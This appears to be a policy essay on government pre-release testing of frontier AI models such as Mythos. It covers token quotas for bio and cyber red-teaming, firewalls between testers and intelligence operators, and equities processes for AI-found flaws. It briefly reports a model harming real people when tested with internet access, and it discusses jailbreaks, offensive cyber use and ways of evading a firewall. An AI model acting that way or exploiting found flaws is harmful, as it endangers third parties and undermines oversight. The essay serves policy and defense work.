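The biologists have 300 written questions. Asking each one 20 times, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, takes 60 million tokens. They also have 20 longer planning tasks, and running each one 10 times, at a million tokens per run, takes another 200 million. Allowing half as much again for preparation and failed runs brings the total to 390 million, so a quota of 400 million tokens is reasonable.

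The cyber team's quota is 5 billion tokens, more than twelve times the biologists' quota. The team needs 2 billion for ten attempts on each of two simulated networks, at the 100 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI has used. It needs about 2 billion more to improve its instructions and tools, and perhaps another billion to examine three real programs.

| | Biological-risk test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
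| Users | Six named biologists and engineers | Eight named security testers |
| Version | Answers biology questions freely; hacking filter on | Attempts attacks freely; biology filter on |
| Targets | Written questions and planning tasks, offline | Two simulated networks and isolated copies of three agreed programs |
| Quota | 400 million tokens | 5 billion tokens |
| End date | 28 March | 31 March, then the safeguarded version until 14 April |

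The biologists get four weeks. The cyber team keeps its reduced-safeguard version until the partners receive the model, then gets two more weeks with the safeguarded version to check late fixes. Neither team can do the other's work, and an intelligence analyst who is not on either list cannot log in.

The quotas would not stop a determined cyber team from misusing its access. UK AISI estimates that a long attempt with a Claude Opus model costs about $85, so the 20 attempts on simulated networks would cost roughly $1,700. Ament and colleagues used a cheaper model and spent about $1,000 attacking each new version of Firefox. A quota large enough for honest testing is probably also large enough for a real attack or two, so protection against misuse has to come mainly from the logs and the restrictions on targets.

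### When the scope is wrong

The clearest sign that access is too broad is that it continues after the testers have delivered their report. Another is a quota far above what the test plan requires. If the cyber team in the example needed 5 billion tokens but had 50 billion, someone should ask what the rest were for. An inspector should also worry about a "test network" that closely copies one foreign ministry's systems, or users who never contribute to a report. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a retest after a late fix, but the agency should be able to give it in writing.

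The scope of access can also be too narrow to produce a useful result. To check for this, testers should first try to reproduce something the model is known to do. If the developer reports that its model completes a simulated attack 30% of the time, ten attempts would all fail by chance only about 3% of the time. Ten failures therefore suggest a problem with the testers' access or methods. Other warning signs are scores that are still rising when the quota runs out, as happened with Mythos Preview, and refusals that testers can't distinguish from inability.

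Some testers will object that any narrow scope will miss dangers, because nobody plans a test for something they have not thought of. There is good evidence for this. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack, and UK AISI learned how Mythos 5 would treat real people only because its test had internet access. A strict rule about targets would have prevented the harm, but it would also have kept UK AISI from learning this.

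Järviniemi and colleagues later reproduced that behaviour in a simulation, so studying it did not require live targets, though they already knew what to look for. A reasonable compromise is to let testers see a lot while strictly limiting what they can attack. The agreement could also set aside perhaps a tenth of the quota for unplanned experiments on the same isolated systems, and let the developer approve a wider scope within a day if testers find something alarming.

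Developers may also have their own reasons to keep the scope narrow. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on their discretion, and a company close to a launch may not want testers to find an expensive problem. The European regulation requires developers to remove constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. No published American term requires this, so a tester in Washington who gets too little access can complain to the developer but has no stated right to more.

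## Choosing who tests and separating them from operators

A test plan can name eight testers and confine them to isolated targets, but their employer may have other uses for the model. American officials have not agreed on who that employer should be. By May 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large AI evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's spy agencies. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce Department officials objected that companies would be less willing to volunteer their models and that safety testing would become national security work.

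### Four kinds of tester

A civilian institute such as CAISI does not break into foreign networks, so it gains little by keeping a flaw secret. It can also publish what it finds. Senator Budd's office points to CAISI's public evaluations of DeepSeek's models, in which CAISI warned businesses about security weaknesses before they adopted the models.

CAISI's main weakness is its small size. Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, while UK AISI has three times the staff and a much larger budget. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing. The biology and cyber teams in the example above, which worked on one model from one developer, had 14 members in total, equal to nearly half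 of CAISI's staff.

A small office is also easy to overrule. In May the White House had CAISI delete its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Gold's unnamed sources. It later told the center to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. Even a civilian tester with no interest in spying may therefore be unable to warn the public or other agencies.

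The NSA has far more money than CAISI and knows things that CAISI does not. It can compare a model's attacks with those of foreign intelligence services and tell whether its own staff already knew about a flaw the model finds. Lawfare acknowledges that the intelligence agencies have deep expertise in cybersecurity but notes that CAISI has a head start in testing models. According to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Representative Himes thought it "insane" to deny the NSA the best hacking tools but also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

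If testers at a civilian institute found a way to make the public version of a model write working cyberattacks, they would tell the developer. An agency that also runs operations might prefer not to, because its officers could use the same method from an ordinary customer account that nobody would trace to the US government. Even without any dishonesty, its managers could delay telling the developer by giving the report a low priority.

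The June order adds another conflict of interest, because the NSA Director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and lowering it could bring the agency more models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models by it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

A joint task force tries to combine the two. CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce can put a weapons scientist, a civilian engineer and a signals intelligence specialist on the same test, and NIST lists conducting evaluations with the intelligence community among CAISI's duties. Senator Budd wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together. But the members return to their own agencies with whatever they have learned. The agencies may also have unequal expertise. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026)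 notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI risks. The NSA lost leaders in a purge in 2025 but largely escaped deep cuts. In a group that included all three agencies, the NSA could end up making most of the technical decisions because it has the most people who understand them.

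Independent evaluators have no intelligence mission. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

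People inside a company can follow a model through its development and see problems that would never come up in a 30-day window. But they depend on the company for access and usually lack classified knowledge. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only a government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. An evaluator without a clearance could fail to recognise that information in the model's output.

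The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. They are less independent of the government, because they work for the Defense Department. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies that do the benchmarking as a strength, but those relationships are a problem for anyone worried about espionage.

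### How the NSA came to use Mythos

The NSA's use of Mythos seems to have expanded within a few months. Almost all public information about it comes from unnamed people, and several of the accounts below are second-hand.

In April 2026 two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. About 40 organisations had the model, of which Anthropic had named 12, and one source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. The sources did not make clear how the agency was using the model, but other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems for flaws. Axios also reported, from two unnamed sources, that CISA did not yet have access. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told Congress that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like". CISA got full access only around 10 June, DiMolfetta reported, and nobody established whether cuts at the agency explained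 the delay.

By the end of April the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft software. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, relays a Bloomberg report in which unnamed officials said the agency was comparing Mythos with its other tools and was impressed by the model's speed. The officials did not say which flaws Mythos had found, or whether the NSA already knew of them. This work fits any of the agency's missions, because both the US government and the governments it spies on run a great deal of Microsoft software.

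In May, Anthropic and the NSA were finalising a contract, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. One reason was that the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run other companies' current models, while Mythos could run on older ones. The contract was to bar the model from processing Americans' data, which would protect Americans from surveillance but not foreign targets such as foreign ministries.

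Early in June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, notes that the newspaper's sources were unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. Later accounts differ on how far the work had gone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the agency was already using the model for such operations, with China and Iran as possible targets. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that the agency had begun to explore the idea and that it was unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation. No public evidence establishes that anyone had, or that Anthropic's engineers took part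 in such an operation.

The government also used Mythos defensively, though one account overstated the results. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An official then told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) relays a more modest account that a single unnamed official gave to the Associated Press. The official said intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems in a red-team exercise, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, and that it had found some within hours. The official did not say that it had exploited them that quickly.

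On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5 because of new export controls on Anthropic. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), an official said the agency's red teams had lost it because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted partner programme. The staff known to have lost access included people defending American networks. An unnamed person said the NSA might still have use of earlier versions under other arrangements. The administration lifted the restrictions a few weeks later.

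The NSA first got Mythos as a partner, not from a CAISI test, and no one has reported that CAISI passed the model, its prompts or its findings to operators. So the case doesn't prove that spies will take over safety testing, although critics of government testing sometimes treat it as proof. The NSA also didn't have the model to itself for a month, since Apple, Microsoft and others had it at about the same time. And if Anthropic's engineers were in the building, the company evidently knew a good deal about what the NSA was doing.

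The case is little comfort to supporters of early access either. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to help defenders, but within about two months one of the partners was reportedly preparing to use the model for offence. Even the strictest firewall around CAISI would have made no difference. A government that wants to keep testing separate from spying therefore has to control every route by which its agencies get a model, including ordinary contracts.

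In Britain, though, the NSA's counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through the tester, UK AISI, Axios reported. They may have used it only to advise on tests or to defend British networks, and nothing public suggests otherwise. But a civilian institute can still give an intelligence agency access to a model, even when the institute itself has no interest in spying.

### Inspectors on loan

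Something similar happened to weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991) set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Iraq was hiding weapons, and the inspectors needed intelligence agencies' aircraft and analysts to find them.

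Scott Ritter, an American inspector, writes in *Endgame* (1999) that the commission began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq hid its weapons. This was a reasonable aim, but the units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to bomb or overthrow him. Ritter writes that the United States took control of the operation in 1998. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's monitoring system without telling the commission.

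The inspections also ended for other reasons. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years, and they left in December 1998, before the main press reports. But the reports made Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies more credible, and UNSCOM never went back.

A UN panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, recommended in March 1999 that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, who led it, defends the one-way rule in *Disarming Iraq* (2004). Governments could tell him where to look but could not expect a private report in return.

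The same rule would suit AI testing. The NSA could give CAISI a set of classified questions, or a simulated network based on real attacks it has seen. CAISI would run the test, so nobody at the NSA would need an account. CAISI would then send its findings to the developer, and the NSA would receive the same report as other agencies. A task force of experts on loan from several agencies is more like UNSCOM, and its members will have the same divided loyalties even if they are honest.

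The analogy is limited because UNSCOM's host was a hostile government, while Anthropic and OpenAI often want to help the NSA. In AI testing, the party that could lose trust is instead a third country or a foreign developer deciding whether to submit its model.

### A standard that NIST could not judge

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has had trouble with the NSA's advice. In 2006, NIST published a standard for generating random numbers, which encryption software needs to make keys that nobody can guess. One of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

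The method relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator multiplied *P* by a secret number to get its next internal state, then multiplied *Q* by that state to get its output. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out that anyone who knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ* could predict all later output after seeing about 32 bytes. The output reveals most of the point *sQ*, where *s* is the current state. Recovering that point and multiplying it by *d* gives *sP*, which gives the next state. Whoever chose the two points could have chosen them so as to know *d*, and nobody else could feasibly work it out.

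Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone, and no public evidence shows that the NSA kept such a number. NIST left the method in its standard for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the method and later removed it. In 2015, Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research, called the agency's failure to drop its support for the method after 2007 regrettable in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.

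Someone other than the NSA may have exploited the weakness. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), studied network equipment from the company Juniper that used the method. In 2012 an unknown attacker broke in and replaced Juniper's value of *Q* with another, taking over a weakness that might have served one country. Whoever knew the secret matching the new value could have read the traffic of Juniper's customers.

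NIST's outside advisers reviewed the affair in 2014. They concluded that NIST should be free to ask the NSA for advice but must have enough cryptographers of its own to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. CAISI, a civilian body with 30 staff, may be in much the same position over AI as NIST was over random numbers. If the NSA tells CAISI that a certain hacking ability is harmless, or that a certain test isn't worth running, CAISI needs someone with the expertise to challenge that advice.

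The AI case is also worse because the NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is classified. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because NIST had published the method, but outsiders will have no chance to find a mistake or a deliberate flaw in the benchmark.

### Splitting an agency or keeping it whole

The Snowden documents also led President Obama to appoint a five-member review group, which included a former acting director of the CIA. In its 2013 report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, the group proposed making the NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, a body within the Defense Department separate from the NSA. It reasoned that staff who find a way into a device or network may be reluctant to see anyone patch it. The group also wanted different people to run the NSA and Cyber Command.

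The government did neither. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and intelligence branches into one operations directorate. In 2019 it again set up a separate cybersecurity directorate, but inside the agency.

Britain also kept the skills together. In October 2016 it opened the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and the public on how to protect themselves, as part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. Ministers argued that the scarce specialists and the secret information were already at GCHQ. They gave the centre a public office in London and a chief executive who talks to the press to make it approachable. But a company that reports a weakness to the centre still has to trust that it keeps some distance from GCHQ's intelligence work.

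No one has a clean comparison of how the two designs have performed, because the countries also differ in size, money and law. Britain keeps cyber defence close to its spies but put its AI testing institute in a civilian department, outside GCHQ. The Brennan Center wants Congress to establish and fund an independent testing authority, which would be a stronger form of separation. Until Congress does so, the separation depends on rules within and between existing agencies.

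### What a firewall consists of

A firewall is a set of rules, staffing decisions and technical barriers that keeps operators from using access granted for testing. Banks use something similar to stop employees who know about a planned merger from telling the traders. The parts an AI tester would need are listed below, each with its most likely failure and the evidence that failure would leave.

| Part | How it fails | How the failure would show |
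|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | Specialists are scarce, so an operational unit borrows a tester | The same names on test and mission rosters |
| Separate budget | An operational unit pays for the testers' computing and expects a favour | Transfers between budgets; computing that matches no test |
| Separate accounts | A tester runs a query for a colleague | Requests about software or organisations outside the test plan |
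| Separate reporting lines | Both lines lead to one director, who orders an exception | Findings that reach operators before the developer |
| Cooling-off period | Managers waive it, or a tester comes back as a contractor | Early transfers; old names on contractors' lists |
| Bar on passing on prompts and exploits | Somebody explains a technique over lunch | Test prompts or code in operational tools |

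Reporting lines are the weakest part of separating testers from operators at the NSA, because the agency's director also commands Cyber Command and would oversee both groups. Rules can require the director to put any exception to the separation in writing and send a copy to an outside inspector, but they cannot stop the director from making one. This is the best reason to put the lead tester in another department, where an exception would need the agreement of two officials with different jobs.

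A cooling-off period stops a person from testing a model and then using it against a foreign network a few days later. Six months seems a reasonable starting point. By then other people would probably have a comparable open-weight model, and the tester's skill at getting the best out of the tested model would be less of an advantage. Knowledge of a developer's monitoring systems may stay useful for longer, so someone who has studied the filters should perhaps wait until the developer confirms that it has replaced them.

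The ban on sharing prompts and exploits with operators is the hardest to enforce, because people can pass on ideas without leaving a record. Testers can make copying detectable by putting distinctive, useless phrases in their prompts and odd variable names in their code, which an inspector can search for in the operators' systems. Someone careful would rewrite everything, but most leaks between colleagues are probably careless. The inspector needs to see the operators' records as well as the testers', because test logs alone can show that a tester misused an account but not that an operator received the result.

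Random checks of test sessions can detect repeated misuse, but they will probably miss a single attack. Suppose a test produces 10,000 sessions with the model, and 20 of them were used for an operation. An inspector who reads 500 sessions at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and reading 1,500 raises the chance to 96%. If there was only one such session, reading 1,500 would give a 15% chance of finding it. One successful attack may be all an operator needs, so an automatic search of every session for software and organisations outside the test plan would be a better safeguard against single attacks.

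Some information has to cross the barrier. If testers discover that a model can break into the control systems of a power company, the people defending that company need to know quickly. The rules should name who may receive such a warning and what it may contain. CISA is the natural recipient for civilian networks, since it doesn't conduct espionage. The warning can describe the weakness and the protection without including a working attack. (What the government should then tell the software's maker is a matter for the rules on disclosure.)

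None of this appears in the published American order, though the unpublished framework that CBS News described may include some of it.

### The case against separation

Few people know how to attack a well-defended network, and separating testers from operators requires finding two groups of them. The separation also keeps civilian testers away from real operations, where they would learn attackers' current methods. After a few years, they might be testing models against outdated methods. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that even its outside assessors would add time and cost.

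Recruiting testers is much harder than paying for them. CAISI's budget is at most about $500,000 per staff member, including computing, so eight more cyber testers might cost $4 million a year. But CAISI would have to find eight people who are good enough and would rather work for a standards agency than for a company or the NSA.

The more serious objection is that separating testers from operators slows the response. When intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified systems, the same people could find a weakness, understand how a foreign service would use it and tell the network's owners. If those people are separated, somebody has to write a report, clear it and send it across. If attackers can build a working exploit in 12 hours, as GLM-5.3 did in the Firefox experiment, a three-day delay could be damaging. This is a good argument, and essentially the British one for placing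 the National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ.

That is a reason to give defenders their own access, but they don't need to share the testers'. An NSA red team that wants to check classified networks can have a separate agreement with the developer, with its own accounts and a list of the systems it may attack. CISA could have another that starts the same day. The firewall would then separate the people who test a developer's unreleased model from the people who attack foreign networks, and American defenders would not have to wait for anything to cross it.

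Operators would lose less than the objection implies. Cyber Command is building systems that let its staff switch between models from any supplier, even Chinese open-source ones. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios in April that operators were "very well set for what they need right now". If he is right, they can manage without the copy that the testers are using.

A small country with a dozen capable specialists cannot split them into testers and operators and keep both groups useful. It could leave the testing of unreleased models to a body like METR or an ally's civilian institute and ask only for the results. If it insists on using the same specialists for both jobs, it should at least tell the developer that its testers also work for the intelligence service.

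## Handling what the tests find

Keeping operators out of a test does not determine how the government uses the results. A civilian tester who has never worked in intelligence can still give a list of zero-days to someone who works there.

Some test results are facts about the model, such as an attack it can complete or a trick that gets past its filters. Others are flaws the model found in somebody else's software during testing. The two kinds need to go to different people, because only the developer can fix the model's filters and usually only the software's maker can fix the software. Of the deadlines below, the seven business days come from American policy and the rest are a judgement.

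| Finding | Who hears first | By when | Who hears later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick that defeats the model's safeguards | The developer | Within a day | Other developers, if it works on their models; the public, in outline, after the repair |
| A dangerous ability | The developer and the agencies that defend networks | Once a second run confirms it | The public, when the model is released |
| A flaw in other software | The software's maker | Within seven business days | CISA, if infrastructure is at risk; the public, after a patch |

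If the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs will record the software flaws it finds. An agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret would then have to rely on a private company not to disclose it.

Britain and the United States have formal procedures for handling software flaws, but there seems to be no comparable procedure for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The American procedure covers weaknesses in information systems, and officials could argue either way about whether a jailbreak is one. An access agreement should therefore require testers to report every jailbreak to the developer.

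### The American equities process

An equities process is a government procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence use. The "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the decision. The White House published the current American charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, on 15 November 2017, after attackers used a Microsoft Windows flaw that the NSA had kept. The NSA had built an exploit for the flaw, called EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used the exploit and cost industry hundreds of millions of dollars, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*.

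Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw first checks that it is new and not publicly known. It then sends the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and any agency with an interest has five more to agree or object. If one objects, specialists get seven business days to settle the dispute. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

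If the government decides to disclose a flaw, it tells the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the flaw every year. A disputed flaw can take 13 business days to reach the board and, after the board decides, another seven to reach the maker. Those 20 business days are about as long as a 30-day access window.

Ten departments and agencies have seats on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Most of them do little or no hacking, so SecurityWeek seems to go too far in calling the result effectively an intelligence agency's decision, though the NSA does control the paperwork.

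The board considers four groups of factors. Defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, taking into account whether the government could get the same result another way. It also considers the government's relations with industry and with other countries. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

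The exceptions matter for AI testing because agreements with private companies or foreign partners, including nondisclosure agreements, can limit the government's freedom to disclose. A developer would mostly want the nondisclosure terms in the White House order to protect its own secrets, but a carelessly drafted clause could also cover everything the model produced, including its discovery of a flaw in a hospital's software. An access agreement should state that its nondisclosure terms do not apply to flaws in third-party software.

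Another exception lets flaws skip the board if they come from security researchers' work and the government intends to disclose them quickly. CAISI's testers could plausibly use it to report flaws straight to software makers. The June order neither requires nor forbids this.

Few numbers about the process are public. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported on the government's first public count of disclosures, which showed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year. The count did not include how many flaws the government had kept secret.

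### The British version

Britain published its own process a year after the Americans. The National Cyber Security Centre's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* acknowledged that the agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret because they judge that this serves national security better. Ian Levy, then the centre's technical director, said the default was "to tell the vendor and have them fix it".

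The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from the office that oversees British surveillance powers (IPCO), describes the three bodies involved. A technical panel draws its experts from the intelligence agencies. An equity board, usually chaired by a senior civil servant from the National Cyber Security Centre, brings in other departments as required. An oversight committee under the centre's chief executive checks that the process is working and handles cases the board refers to it. The agencies review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

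The main difference is that an agency that spies abroad has the key role in Washington, while in London it belongs to the chief executive of the body that defends British networks. SecurityWeek suggests that the British arrangement gives more weight to domestic harm. But that body is part of GCHQ, and in exceptional cases the chief executive can refer a decision to GCHQ's director and then to the Foreign Secretary.

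Britain also lets an outside body, IPCO, oversee its equities process. At the invitation of GCHQ's director, IPCO's inspectors visited the agency twice in 2019, observed a board meeting and recommended changes. IPCO's *The Equities Process* notes that regulations put the oversight on a statutory footing in December 2022. In 2018, before these visits, SecurityWeek had doubted that IPCO could do much, because the law forbids it to jeopardise intelligence operations. The American charter provides for an annual report but not for an equivalent inspector.

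Each country exempts flaws that the other has shared with it from its own review. This made sense when the partner had usually considered the same decision already. But CAISI and UK AISI may be testing the same model in the same month, and a flaw that a British team shares with CAISI could go unreviewed in both countries if each assumes the other is handling it. The country whose testers find a flaw should have to decide what to do with it before sharing it.

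### Flaws by the thousand

Neither government designed its process for a tool that finds flaws in bulk. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reported AI-discovered vulnerabilities numbered in the single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software in early 2026, and Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones. By comparison, the American government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in a year.

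The paperwork is probably the smaller problem. At 15 minutes per flaw, each of the ten agencies would need 2,500 hours to get through 10,000 flaws, or somewhat more than one person's working year. That is manageable, but an official who handles 30 flaws a day will mostly be approving other people's recommendations.

A more serious difficulty is that both governments decide about flaws one at a time, although the risks from those decisions add up. IPCO raised this in 2019, when AI had found few if any zero-days. Its inspectors saw GCHQ making careful decisions about individual vulnerabilities but questioned how far it was assessing "the aggregate risk of these decisions over time".

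The more flaws an agency keeps, the more likely it is that someone else will find one of them. At the 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate from the RAND study, an agency that keeps one flaw has a 94% chance that nobody else finds it within a year. If it keeps 9% of 200 flaws, it has 18, and there is a 65% chance that someone finds at least one of them within a year, assuming rediscoveries are independent. If it keeps 9% of 10,000, it has 900, and others would find about 50 of them a year. These figures all use a rediscovery rate from before capable AI models.

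The board also considers how likely others are to find a flaw. In a pre-release test, officials know that within weeks other organisations will have the same model and may point it at the same program. Testers can estimate the risk by running the search again. If the model finds the flaw in eight of ten fresh attempts, the first partner to try will probably find it too. This risk should tip many decisions towards disclosure, because a flaw that won't stay secret for long is worth little to an intelligence service. It may also tempt an agency to use the flaw quickly, before the access window closes.

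The security company Rapid7 wants the government to update the equities process, fund the public databases of known flaws, and get AI laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities in a standard form. Rapid7 sells security products, so it has an interest in these changes, but the request is reasonable. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a paper that describes growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. The paper calls for a coordinated effort among governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency responders.

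One workable change would be to put the burden on agencies that want to keep a flaw secret. Any flaw a pre-release model finds would be reported automatically to the software's maker after seven business days unless an agency asked in writing to withhold it. The board would then review only those requests. It could also cap the total number of flaws the government may hold, so that an agency wanting to keep a new one would have to give up an old one. Intelligence officers would object that whether they can keep a useful flaw should not depend on how many others they hold. But a cap would make them choose which flaws matter most, and nothing public indicates that anyone does this now.

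### The clearinghouse

The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up its clearinghouse for software flaws. The government announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), twelve days late. In its announcement, the White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in vulnerabilities and arranging checks on them.

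In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as a way to take in AI-assisted vulnerability reports, validate them and remove duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Qualifying reports become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate disclosure with software makers. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute provides the platform, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* by the law firm Wiley. An unnamed senior official told The Record that engineers from industry and government were sorting and fixing flaws, that closed models such as Mythos would help find more, and that administrators were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks.

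Removing duplicates is useful. If five companies run the same model on the same library, its maintainers could receive one report from Gold Eagle instead of five. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

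But too few vulnerabilities get repaired. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and cannot direct companies to fix anything. The consultancy Luta Security compares a clearinghouse without the internal capacity to process reports to an organism with no digestive system. The comparison seems to fit volunteer-run projects, which may have one or two people to handle everything Gold Eagle sends. Funding maintainers would probably help these projects more than faster sorting would.

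It is also unclear who can read the incoming reports. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The Defense Department is a partner, and the order has the Treasury consult the NSA. The NSA's defensive staff could help, since they may know which flaws foreign services are already using. But the NSA's operators could use the reports against foreign networks, and no published rule appears to stop them. Agencies also don't have to submit the flaws they find with a pre-release model, so Gold Eagle could receive reports from industry while the government withholds its own findings.

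### Reporting duties in China and Europe

China is an example of how a reporting system can supply an intelligence service with security flaws. Since 1 September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, when they will rarely have a patch. The rules also bar anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

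*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, used public Chinese documents to show that the ministry shares reports with the national emergency response centre. The centre's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security company that has worked for the army. The study showed how companies' reports could reach Chinese intelligence, but could not show that any particular report had been used in an attack.

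The rule has affected behaviour. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a logging library that much of the internet uses, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the library. The ministry complained that the company had not told it promptly and suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months. As AI finds more flaws in Chinese products, the ministry will receive more reports under this rule of flaws that have not yet been fixed.

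American practice differs from China's in that reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary and nobody punishes a researcher for going to the software's maker first. In both systems, though, defenders and spies may have access to the reports the government receives. China's rule also weakens the American case for keeping flaws secret, since a flaw that an American agency is saving for later use may already have reached the Ministry of State Security through a Chinese company's report.

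The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must submit a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A flaw that an AI model finds during a test does not trigger the duty, because no malicious actor has exploited it.

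More than 50 security specialists objected to the draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services could misuse and criminals could steal. They also feared that manufacturers would become less willing to work with researchers. The signatories wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for surveillance or offence, and a deadline that starts only once a fix exists.

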